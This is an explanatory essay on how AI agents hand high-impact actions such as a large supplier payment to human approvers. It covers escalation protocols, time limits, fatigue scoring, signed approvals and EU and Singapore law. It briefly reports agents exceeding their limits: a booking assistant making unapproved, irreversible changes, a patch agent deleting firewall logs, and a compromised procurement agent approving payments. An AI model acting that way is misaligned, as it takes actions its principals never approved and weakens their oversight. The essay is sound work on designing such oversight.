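# Handing high-impact decisions from AI agents to people and organisations

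## What it means for an AI agent to hand over a decision

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as making payments, changing code or sending messages. Some of these actions have consequences too large for the agent to decide on alone. The agent, or the software that supervises it, can then suspend the action and send the decision to a person, role or body with the authority to make it. This is usually called escalation, and the recipient is the target authority.

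### Agents and high-impact actions

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, works from features that agents usually share: they plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A model on its own only returns text, and the control around it makes it an agent. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides that control into planning, memory, tool use, observation of results and a way of stopping. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the model's text becomes a decision when a planning component takes it up, and an action when the agent calls a tool that can alter something outside the agent.

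A high-impact action is one whose harm, if the action is wrong, would be severe, widespread or hard to undo. Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft protocol submitted to the internet's main standards body, gives the example of an agent about to advance a patient's chemotherapy cycle. Reach is how many people or systems a single action affects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the cyber security agencies of five countries wrote together, describes an agent that installs software patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its access allows it.

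*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the plainest example of an irreversible action, which is sending an email. But a birthday greeting to a client is as impossible to recall as a leaked contract, so the test should be whether anyone can undo the harm. Sometimes a record is easy to change back but the harm remains. IMDA points to actions that trigger later obligations, such as entering into a contract or a sale. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes a list from the five-country guidance of actions that need a person's approval because errors would have such serious consequences: system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records.

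An invented company's payments agent proposes to pay 480,000 euros to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The treasurer is the target authority for this payment, and the finance director comes next on the designation chain, the ordered list of authorities to contact if the first does not answer. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have altered the details to divert the money, which the company may then never recover. The five-country guidance describes a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity.

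### Ability, permission, the right to decide, and answering for the result

The payments agent's software and credentials determine whether it can send the 480,000 euros, and the company determines whether it has permission to. Two separate questions are who has the right to decide on this payment and who is accountable for the loss if the money goes to a thief. Ability, permission, the right to decide and accountability are easy to confuse, partly because one person in a small firm may hold all four.

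An AI system's abilities stay the same from one setting to another, but what it is permitted to do depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for deployed robots, gives the example of a robot that can administer medication but is not authorised to do so in a clinic. In an Australian incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. The booking system evidently let the agent do these things, but that does not mean the agent should have done them. In its notice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person in place to review and approve what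 agents do.

Permission to carry out an action also doesn't include the right to decide on it. A clerk who enters a transfer that the treasurer has approved has permission to execute it but didn't decide to make it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as the standing to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action. It assigns authority separately for each action, so one participant may propose an action, another execute it, and another approve or stop it. An AI critic in a research team may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same distinction in lending, between a model that scores a loan applicant and an agent that declines the application and records the refusal. Freedom to choose the steps doesn't give an agent the right to decide either,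 and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, treats delegated decision authority separately from autonomy. A payments agent might plan all its work unaided and still have no right to decide on a particular transfer. It could also influence the treasurer, who does have that right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this kind of indirect influence alongside technical access that exceeds authorisation.

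That leaves the question of who is accountable for the result. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, treats ownership as the tie between an agent and the human responsible for it, and delegation as a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. When the period ends, the delegation lapses but Alice still owns the agent. Records need to show both the agent that acted and the person responsible for it, since a payment log that lists only the credentials used to send the money would identify only the agent. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) therefore separates the responsible participant from the authenticated actor. IMDA holds that humans must remain accountable whatever the agent does. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that an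 organisation may hold a person responsible for outcomes that the person had no meaningful way to control.

### Why confidence does not settle who decides

Suppose the payments agent reports that it is 99 per cent sure the new bank details are genuine. That estimate is about the supplier and has no bearing on who may release 480,000 euros, which depends on how the company has distributed authority. Feeling certain would not give a junior clerk that authority either. The estimate may also be unreliable. If a fraudster has altered the supplier's record, the agent may be basing its confidence on the altered record, which would make the number high when it should be low.

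The judgment of human staff gives organisations some protection. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that an employee who is able and formally authorised to take an action may still hold back because the circumstances call for another approval. Professional obligations and the prospect of losing a job encourage that restraint. Shajari argues that software agents do not face penalties as people do, and that organisations cannot assume an agent will notice an exceptional case and limit itself. If so, the limit has to come from outside the agent.

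Sato's draft protocol lets policy require human approval "regardless of agent capability", and no operator setting can switch off review for actions in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. For several other triggers, including an exhausted budget, the supervising software must escalate without waiting for the agent to report that it is unsure. The draft is slightly inconsistent here, because it forbids confidence thresholds for this whole group of triggers but includes one in its trigger for suspected legal violations. Sato deliberately lets an agent escalate when it is unsure, but does not let a confident agent skip an escalation that policy requires.

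An agent's better record on fraud than the treasurer's may be a good reason for the company to let it decide, but the agent has no right to do so until the company changes its rules. Under Shajari's scheme, an agent's authority can grow as evidence in its favour accumulates and shrink when that evidence no longer applies, but it always stays below a ceiling that the people in charge have declared. They may also choose to keep the ceiling low. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a working data engineering agent that its assessors rated at a high level of capability but deliberately held to a lower level of permitted autonomy because of risk, reversibility and the organisation's readiness.

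### What counts as handing over a decision

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, write that an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. Several of these actions involve sending a person a message, and the messages can look alike to the treasurer who receives them. The actions differ in who makes the decision and what happens if nobody replies.

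| What the payments agent does | Who decides on the payment | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Notifies: pays the supplier and tells the treasurer | The agent | The money has already gone |
| Asks for information: "Did the supplier announce a change of bank?" | The agent, once it has the answer | The agent waits, or goes ahead, according to its instructions |
| Escalates: proposes the payment and suspends it | The treasurer | The payment stays suspended while the finance director is tried |
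| Gives up the task: returns the invoice to the accounts team | A person, who also does the remaining work | The invoice sits with the team |

In Tallam's definition of escalation, the agent resumes only after the higher authority responds, so the notification in the first row does not qualify. Asking for clarification is harder to distinguish from escalating. Under Sato's draft, a person who supplies a requested clarification by choosing "approve" also authorises the agent to proceed. A treasurer who believed she was only answering a question about a bank could therefore release the payment without realising it, unless the request made clear what her answer would do.

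IMDA's case study of Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, shows the difference between escalating a decision and giving up a whole task. When a connection between two systems fails, the Dayos agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer has to sign off before anything runs. Here the agent escalates only the decision. People handle production deployments and security changes entirely themselves.

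Writers also disagree about who may receive an escalation. Tallam allows a human, an agent with more authority or an external workflow, while Sato allows only a natural person.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it can happen. A human on the loop supervises the agent as it acts and can intervene. The difference matters most when that person is unavailable. Suppose the treasurer is in a meeting when the agent is ready to pay a supplier 480,000 euros. If she is in the loop, the payment waits until she approves it, whereas if she is on the loop, it goes out unless she stops it.

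Real arrangements often mix the two. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can also pause it or take over at any time, so she is in the loop for payments and on the loop for the rest. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the person only observes, and may audit the agent's actions afterwards. An audit after a payment is weaker than supervision on the loop because it cannot stop the payment. Live supervision can also come too late, because, as IMDA notes, agents make decisions so quickly that it is difficult to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

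### From levels of automation to agents with tools

Engineers were grading how much a machine decides long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one the person does everything, and at level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The two loops are in the middle of the scale. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level six it informs the person in time to stop it. Mirsky and colleagues still treat a ten-level scale as the canonical example of its kind. Zheng and colleagues recount that Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a finer version. It grades the gathering of information,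 its analysis, the choice of action and the execution separately, so a system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. Language models became part of this history once they could use tools. ReAct, a method from 2022 that Wang and colleagues count among the foundations of current agents, has a model alternate between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. By 2026 IMDA was describing agents that operate a computer and browser directly and can do whatever a person could do with them, while the five countries' cyber security agencies were advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

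People disagree about who should make the high-impact decisions that AI agents raise. One view, close to what the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in July, is that a person should approve each high-impact action before it happens. Critics reply that people often approve an agent's proposal without forming their own judgment. Others would leave most cases to automated reviewers and the rest to people. These reviewers are separate AI systems that allow, block or escalate an agent's proposed actions.

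## How a proposed action reaches a named authority

Some software has to hold back a high-impact action, reach whoever has the right to decide on it and carry out their decision, whether people approve every such action or only the few that automated reviewers refer to them. Tallam's architecture for supervising agents describes this step briefly, and Sato's draft protocol, the Human Escalation Mechanism, describes it in far more detail. Both are proposals. Tallam tested the component that evaluates policy but not the whole system with a live agent, and Sato's draft contains no measurements.

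### Tallam's escalate operation

Tallam divides control over an agent into five layers, called planes. The first decides whether what the agent intends is acceptable, and the other four enforce that decision on the network, identities, devices and data. The first plane checks the agent at seven points, from the first plan to the final audit record. At any point, it can let the agent continue or use one of six operations, including "escalate".

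Escalate takes three inputs: the execution state (σ), the escalation context (κ) and the target authority (α). The execution state is a saved copy of the agent's progress. When the payments agent is about to send 480,000 euros, this includes the payment instruction and a token that stops the payment from going out twice. The context is what the target will see, such as a summary of the plan. The software registers the case as pending with the target, and the agent stays suspended until the target responds.

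The point at which the agent stops partly determines what the target can judge. In Tallam's example, the software escalates a whole plan that exceeds a risk threshold, before the agent has acted on any of it. If the software waited until payment, the treasurer would have an exact amount and account number, but the software would have less information about the agent's goal.

The treasurer replies with one of the six operations. She could pause the payment until the bank has confirmed the account, escalate it to the finance director, or defer it until an automatic check has finished. She could narrow the agent's permissions so that it can pay only accounts the company has used before, or modify the payment, for example by reducing it to a small test transfer. Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it has done since. Tallam concedes that some actions have effects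 that cannot be reversed, and wants policy to authorise those actions explicitly.

None of the six is a plain yes or no, although in Tallam's own example the agent waits for an explicit accept or reject. Tallam treats permission as the absence of intervention and, in a comparison with older access-control systems, represents refusal as an indefinite pause. Anyone building this for a treasurer would have to add a "reject" button. Escalate also has no time limit, while pause has an optional one and defer has a deadline, so an agent that escalated a decision would wait forever if its target never answered.

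### From trigger to waiting in Sato's draft

Sato's draft supplies the time limits. Tom Sato, of the Japanese company MyAuberge, published version 07 on 5 September 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF has not endorsed it. In June the IETF listed version 04 as an individual submission with no publication stream. The text is also unfinished, as version 07 still leaves a designated person's obligations to a later document. Version 05 lacked the body of several sections, including those on decision types and time limits, which version 06 restored.

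The process starts with a trigger, such as a policy that refers certain payment decisions to a person, or a report from the agent that it is unsure. The supervising software then puts the agent's session into a pending state and sends a signed request to the first person on the designation chain. Neither the agent nor the application it runs in can switch this process off.

While the decision is pending, the software rejects every attempt by the agent to change anything under its control. The payments agent can still read records and plan its next steps, but it can't send the money or edit the supplier's file. It may communicate with the treasurer only through the supervising software. If a second trigger fires for the same payment, the software adds the new information to the existing request and sends it again, so she doesn't receive two competing requests. If the company cancels the wider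 task in the meantime, the software ends the session and withdraws the request. Without that rule, a late approval could release a payment for a cancelled task.

### Time limits and silence

Each person on the chain has a time limit, which Sato sets at no less than 60 seconds. The limit starts when the request is delivered. If delivery fails, the software immediately moves on to the next person.

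The software also prompts a person who hasn't responded, by default after five minutes, and may do so at most three times. After the third unanswered prompt, it must treat that person's time as used up, whatever limit the company set. A company could easily miss that, with the default interval, someone away from her desk loses the decision after 15 to 20 minutes even if the company meant to give her four hours. To give her the full four hours, the company would also have to lengthen the interval between prompts.

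A person who is present but not ready can normally defer once, for no longer than the original limit. A chain of *n* people with a limit of *T* each can therefore hold a decision for about 2*nT*. For two people with an hour each, that is four hours. A second trigger may add to that.

The company has to choose in advance what happens when someone doesn't answer in time. The software can pass the request to the next person, suspend the action, end the agent's session, or in some cases approve the action automatically. If nobody on the chain answers, the software can no longer approve the action automatically. It suspends the action unless the company has chosen to end the session, and a suspended action stays that way until someone deals with it by hand.

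The draft forbids treating silence as approval for any action the company has labelled high-value. The software must refuse to load a configuration that would allow this, so the mistake is found before any payment is waiting. This protection depends on the company applying the label. A separate rule protects some actions the company failed to label, by forbidding approval by silence for anything that reached a person through a policy requiring review. The draft is less complete for other triggers. It allows automatic approval for some monitoring alerts after a fresh policy check, and doesn't specify whether silence can count as approval for a low-value action that an agent escalated because it was unsure.

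Suspension is clearly the better default for the 480,000-euro payment, because the company may owe the supplier interest if it pays late, but may be unable to recover money sent to a thief. Suspension is less clearly right when an agent proposes to disconnect an infected server at three in the morning, since the infection can spread while the agent waits.

### Six answers and no plain refusal

Sato defines six core decision types.

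| Decision | What it would do to the 480,000-euro payment |
|---|---|
| Approve | The payment goes out if policy also permits it |
| Approve with constraints | The payment goes out only under added conditions, such as a lower maximum amount |
| Redirect | The payment does not go out, and the agent may take another action that the treasurer names |
| Terminate | The agent's session ends and its authorisation for the task is revoked |
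| Defer | The payment stays suspended and the treasurer gets more time |
| Approve with payment | Not available here: this buys the agent more computing resources when its own budget is short |

This list has no exact option for a treasurer who only wants to refuse a payment. She could redirect the agent to a harmless action, if she can think of one that policy permits. She could terminate the session, but that also stops the agent's other work in it, and the software rejects a termination without a written safety reason. An ordinary approval needs no explanation, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations, where it also needs written reasons. The draft therefore makes stopping a payment more work than approving it, which is a poor incentive in a system meant to protect against bad payments.

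The draft does have a seventh decision, deny, but only for requests for clarification or confirmation made before an action. Sato notes that it is unsettled whether deny should become a separate decision type or be folded into redirect or terminate. A company can work around this limit by marking a type of payment as irreversible and requiring confirmation for it, which lets the treasurer deny the payment. However, the draft's list of answers to a confirmation request leaves out redirect and defer, so she can refuse the payment but can't ask for more time. It would be simpler to offer every decision for every escalation.

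### Approval within policy

An approval under Sato's draft doesn't override company policy. After the treasurer approves a payment, the software evaluates it against rules written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. If the rules forbid the payment, it doesn't go out. Sato requires both checks because the treasurer judges whether a particular payment makes sense in the circumstances, while the policy determines whether the company allows payments of that kind at all.

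Suppose the new account is in a country to which the company has banned transfers. A treasurer who overlooks this, or is pressed to hurry, can't release the money by approving it. Even if she has good reason to make an exception, she must first have the policy changed, which may take days and may require someone else's agreement. That delay seems acceptable for payments of this size, and the change leaves a record of who made the exception.

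Conditions that the treasurer adds become part of the same policy evaluation. She can give them an expiry time, but the draft is unclear about what happens afterwards. Under one rule, the software ignores her conditions when it evaluates a payment that starts after they expire. The next rule describes the software rejecting an attempt because the conditions have expired. If she approved a maximum of 100,000 euros until five o'clock, only rejection would respect her decision, because the first rule would remove her maximum after five.

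### Tying an approval to one action

An approval is useful as evidence only if it shows what the person approved. In Sato's draft, the treasurer's digital signature covers the escalation's ID number, her identifier, her decision and the time. It doesn't cover the amount or the recipient. Those belong in the escalation request, which the supervising software signs separately.

Anyone who relies on her approval therefore has to check both signatures and confirm that the action in the request matches the payment about to go out. Her signature alone would prove only that she approved an escalation with a certain number, not what the escalation was about. Sato's request form has a field for the requested action but no separate fields for an amount or account number. A company using it for payments would have to make sure the signed text includes the amount and account number, or there would be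 nothing precise to compare with the payment.

The approval also has to work only once. To prevent reuse, the software accepts a decision only while the escalation is pending, and it logs any later attempt. Version 06 of the draft corrected an earlier version's claim that the signature prevented reuse, since a copy of a genuine signature is still valid.

*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, has a named approver sign the exact action with a key that only the approver holds, and the authorisation can be used for one action only. A third party can verify the receipt offline without trusting the company's own logs, which is a considerable advantage for payments between organisations. An auditor investigating the 480,000 euros could check one receipt instead of matching two records held by the company under investigation.

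Neither design protects the treasurer from her own mistakes. If the new account belongs to a thief and she approves the transfer, the signatures will prove that she approved it.

### Detecting approval fatigue

Sato also tries to detect when a person has stopped paying attention. Before accepting each approval, the supervising software calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1, which it never shows to the person. With the default weights, the score is

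0.25*L* + 0.20*V* + 0.20*R* + 0.20*S* + 0.15*E*

Each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1. *L* falls when the person answers faster than usual and reaches 0 when they take less than three seconds per decision. *V* falls with each identical decision in a row and reaches 0 after ten. *R* is the share of recommended written reasons that the person supplied. *S* falls as the session gets longer, and *E* falls with signs of strain, such as erratic response times.

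The fatigue rule applies when the score is below 0.40 and at least one of three other signs is present: three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, a drop of more than 60 per cent in response time over the last five approvals, or written reasons for fewer than a tenth of the approvals where the draft recommends them. The software then shows the person the reason for the interruption and accepts no approvals from her for 30 minutes by default. The suspension applies only to approvals, so it doesn't prevent her from stopping an agent. The draft requires a second person on the chain who can take over. When the suspension ends, the software must show her the waiting requests again before she can approve any of them.

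In Sato's example, a procurement agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three, and the software blocks further approvals.

The default weights don't always produce that result. Suppose the treasurer, one hour into an eight-hour session, approves ten requests in a row in two seconds each. *L* and *V* are 0, while *S* and *E* are still 1. If the draft recommended written reasons and she gave none, *R* is 0 and the score is 0.35, so the rule applies. But the draft recommends reasons for approvals with constraints and makes them optional for plain ones. If no reasons were due, *R* would presumably be 1 and the score 0.55. The rule would not apply, and the software would not log a warning, which it does only for scores below 0.55. A company could fix this by giving speed and repetition more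 weight or by asking for a reason with every large payment.

If more than 40 per cent of the requests behind a low score came from a single agent session in the last 15 minutes, the software raises an alert instead of making the approver rest. Sato intends this to protect approvers from an agent that floods them with requests. But the procurement example also involves a single agent, so its approver would probably get the alert and no rest.

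Even with better settings, the rule measures speed and repetition, not whether the decisions were right. Ten quick approvals of routine invoices may all be correct, while a person who waits 45 seconds before every click without reading anything would keep a perfect score for speed.

### The payment from proposal to decision

The invented company marks payments to changed bank details as high-value and irreversible, and requires confirmation for them. The treasurer has an hour to respond, and then the finance director has an hour. The company uses the default interval for prompts.

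| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent proposes the payment. The software suspends it and sends the request to the treasurer, who is in a meeting with her phone off. |
| 14:05, 14:10 and 14:15 | The software prompts her and gets no reply. |
| 14:20 | The software treats her time as used up, 40 minutes before her hour is over. The finance director has the request within 30 seconds. |
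| 14:30 | The finance director acknowledges the request and phones the supplier, using the number in the original contract. |
| 15:10 | The supplier says that it has not changed banks. The finance director denies the payment. |
| 15:25 | The treasurer comes out of her meeting, sees the first message and approves the payment. The software rejects her approval because the escalation is closed. |

The money stays in the company's account, and the log records who refused the payment and when. If the finance director had also been unreachable, the payment would have been suspended from about 14:40.

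The outcome depended partly on when the meeting ended. Sato's draft lets the software accept a decision from anyone on the chain while the escalation is pending, and it has no rule that people lose this right once their time runs out. If the treasurer had come out at 14:50 and approved, the payment would apparently have gone out while the finance director was still on the phone. A company should accept decisions only from the person whose turn it is, or at least tell the treasurer that the finance director has taken over.

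### Persons, roles, committees and other agents

Sato requires a proposed action to go to a person, while Tallam also allows it to go to another agent. Allowing agents can make the process faster, since they can answer within seconds at any hour. It is also compatible with the view that automated reviewers should settle most cases.

Tallam limits what such an agent could approve. A party can delegate some or all of its own powers, but no more. In Tallam's notation, *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ, where *K*ᵢ is the set of powers held at step *i* of the delegation. A reviewing agent could release the 480,000 euros only if someone with that power had delegated it. The power would still come from a person, but that person might have delegated it months earlier and never hear of this payment. Sato's rule ensures that a particular person receives this request, although the software can only check that the answer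 carries that person's key.

When the target authority is an organisation, some rule has to determine which people answer for it. The simplest rule assigns the decision to a role. Sill's *Human in the loop*, vendor documentation for software that checks agents' purchases against policy, describes a queue of held transactions. A reviewer with the role of Owner or Admin can resolve them, and if nobody does so in time, no charge is made. Using a role is quick because it doesn't depend on one person being at work. But a role alone doesn't make the reviewer independent, since its holder might be the employee who set up the agent or entered the supplier's new details. The company would have to exclude that employee from the decision. It should also record both the role and the individual, much as Okutomi separates the responsible participant from the authenticated actor.

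Requiring two signatures is slower than requiring one but gives more protection. With a committee, the company has to decide how many members must take part and whether a majority is enough. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose each person answers within an hour 80 per cent of the time and rejects 70 per cent of bad payments, and that nobody's answer affects anyone else's.

| Who decides | Everyone needed has answered within an hour | Bad payments that get approved |
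|---|---|---|
| Either of two people who hold a role | 96% | 30% |
| Two people, who must both sign | 64% | 9% |
| A committee of three, all voting, by majority | 51% | 22% |

On these assumptions, requiring two signatures lets through fewer bad payments than the committee and takes less time. A committee makes more sense when its members know different things, for example when a contract raises legal, financial and technical questions no single person could judge. If the committee has to meet in person, its decision may take days.

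The 9 per cent figure holds only if the two approvers check independently. A finance director who sees the treasurer's signature and assumes that she has checked the account adds a delay and hardly any protection. It helps if both receive the request at the same time and neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. They should also use different sources, so one might phone the supplier while the other compares the account with earlier invoices.

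Sato's draft isn't well suited to joint decisions, because the first approval or refusal closes the escalation and a payment can have only one pending escalation at a time. A company that wanted two signatures would have to run two escalations in succession or collect one signature outside the system. Under Tallam's broader definition, the target could be a workflow that gathers both signatures and returns a single answer. Sato also doesn't specify how one organisation would verify that a person in another had approved an action, such as how the company's bank would check the finance director's decision.

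### CHEQ and a working approval system

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) puts the check with the service that receives the agent's request, which in the payment example would be the company's bank. The bank recognises that the request comes from an agent and that the bank's policy requires confirmation for a payment of this size. It holds the payment and replies with web addresses for the next steps. The treasurer logs in to a confirmation server, which may belong to the bank or to a third party that she trusts. She sees the operation and its exact parameters, including the amount and the account, and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, the server signs the record and sends it to the bank. The agent's language model takes no part in the confirmation and can't alter what she sees.

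Sato describes confirmation under CHEQ as the agent's choice, but in Rosenberg and colleagues' text the receiving service decides when to require it. CHEQ improves on Sato's draft by including a plain rejection and a signed record that contains the parameters. It would also protect a company that has no supervising software of its own. However, it works only with services that have adopted it and can recognise an agent. It names no second person to contact and sets no time limit for an answer. It also leaves the login process to verify that whoever logs in is human. The latest version dates from October 2025 and expired in April 2026.

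Developers can already build simpler versions of this. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes an example in which an expense claim waits up to seven days for someone to approve or reject it. The agent doesn't have to keep running in the meantime. If nobody has decided, the example schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24 hours. If there is still no decision after seven days, the process stops with an error and the claim goes unpaid.

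The developer still has to do much of the work. In the example code, the reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log, so the developer has to add the message that would reach the manager. The code records the approver's name but does not require a signature. That may be enough for a taxi receipt, but for the 480,000 euros the company would want proof of who approved which payment.

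## The view that a person should approve each high-impact action

Waiting for a treasurer's decision on a 480,000-euro payment takes time, sometimes hours. People who want human approval for every high-impact action accept that delay. They argue that the treasurer, even if she is no better than the agent at processing invoices, may have information the agent lacks and can refuse for a reason nobody wrote down. Her employer can also hold her to account, and the people affected may have better grounds to accept a decision that a person made.

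Few who hold this view want a person to approve every action. IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

### What a person may know

An agent works from the records and tools the company has connected to it, while the treasurer also talks to people. She may have heard from the supplier's owner that the supplier was unhappy with its bank, or she may know that it never sends invoices in August.

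In February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One order was for 20 million dollars to a foundation in Sri Lanka. Reuters reported the following month that the thieves had misspelt "foundation" as "fandation", prompting Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, to ask Bangladesh about the order. Bangladesh then stopped the payment. A bank could write a rule about spelling mistakes after such a case, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Human attention was still far from a complete defence, as four other orders, worth 81 million dollars in total, reached accounts in the Philippines.

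Knowing an agent's weaknesses can also help reviewers. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual careers or miss how well a candidate communicates. A recruiter who knows this can look again at someone the agent ranked low.

The argument from knowledge depends on the approver knowing something the agent doesn't. If the treasurer sees only the agent's summary of the payment, she knows less about it than the agent does. IMDA similarly points out that people who have agents write software for them may lack the engineering knowledge to review the code.

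### Accountability and legitimacy

A person who is accountable for a decision has to explain it and face the consequences. The company can ask the treasurer what she checked before she approved the payment, and can discipline her if she checked nothing. An agent has no job to lose, and although it can produce an explanation, IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did.

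Accountability may also make people more careful before they approve an action. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid, while those who expected to justify other aspects of their work did not improve in the same way. A company that questions its treasurer only about late payments should therefore not expect her to get better at spotting fraud.

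In the argument from legitimacy, a decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it, even when it goes against them. Someone refused a loan may want to explain a gap in their income to a person who can understand the explanation and change the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that this justifies a general right to a human decision-maker, because human decisions are also often opaque and biased. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

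Huq's objection is strongest where a person would add nothing except their presence. The supplier waiting for 480,000 euros mostly wants the money to arrive in the right account and probably doesn't mind who releases it. The case for human approval of large payments therefore has to rest mainly on knowledge and accountability. Legitimacy matters much more when an agent proposes to dismiss an employee or change a patient's treatment.

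### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems partly according to how risky their use is. Article 14 covers high-risk systems and applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

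Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene. It requires advance approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a person on the loop could often satisfy it in other cases. Before an organisation acts on a biometric identification, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

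Supporters of prior approval can still argue from Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective and to match the risk. Because later review cannot undo an irreversible action, prior approval may be the only effective oversight for some actions. But this is one interpretation of a general duty, and the Act leaves room for others.

Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A job title doesn't prove that someone has these. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

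These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

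Even after December 2027, the Act probably won't require anyone to approve the payment to the supplier, because paying a company's invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list would cover the company's use of an agent to decide whether to dismiss the clerk who entered the new bank details.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the individual's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the individual can still give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

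Article 22 requires a person to take part before the decision is made, unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person must review the decision afterwards if the individual asks.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds that reviewers should consider factors beyond the system's recommendation and the data behind it, which is close to the argument from knowledge.

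The EU's Court of Justice made the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR stricter in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when granting or refusing loans. A refusal may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. This would weaken Article 22 as an argument for human approval, since a company could automate many more decisions and offer human review only afterwards.

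Article 22 protects individuals, so it doesn't cover a payment to a company. It would cover the clerk's dismissal.

### Singapore's guidance

IMDA's framework comes closer to requiring what supporters want. It lists payments, permanent deletion of data and sending communications among the irreversible actions that should need human approval. Under the framework, organisations should also audit approvals afterwards and deny an action by default if no approver can be reached. For high-risk actions, they can require a written reason for either approval or rejection. This is fairer than Sato's draft, which makes refusing more work than approving.

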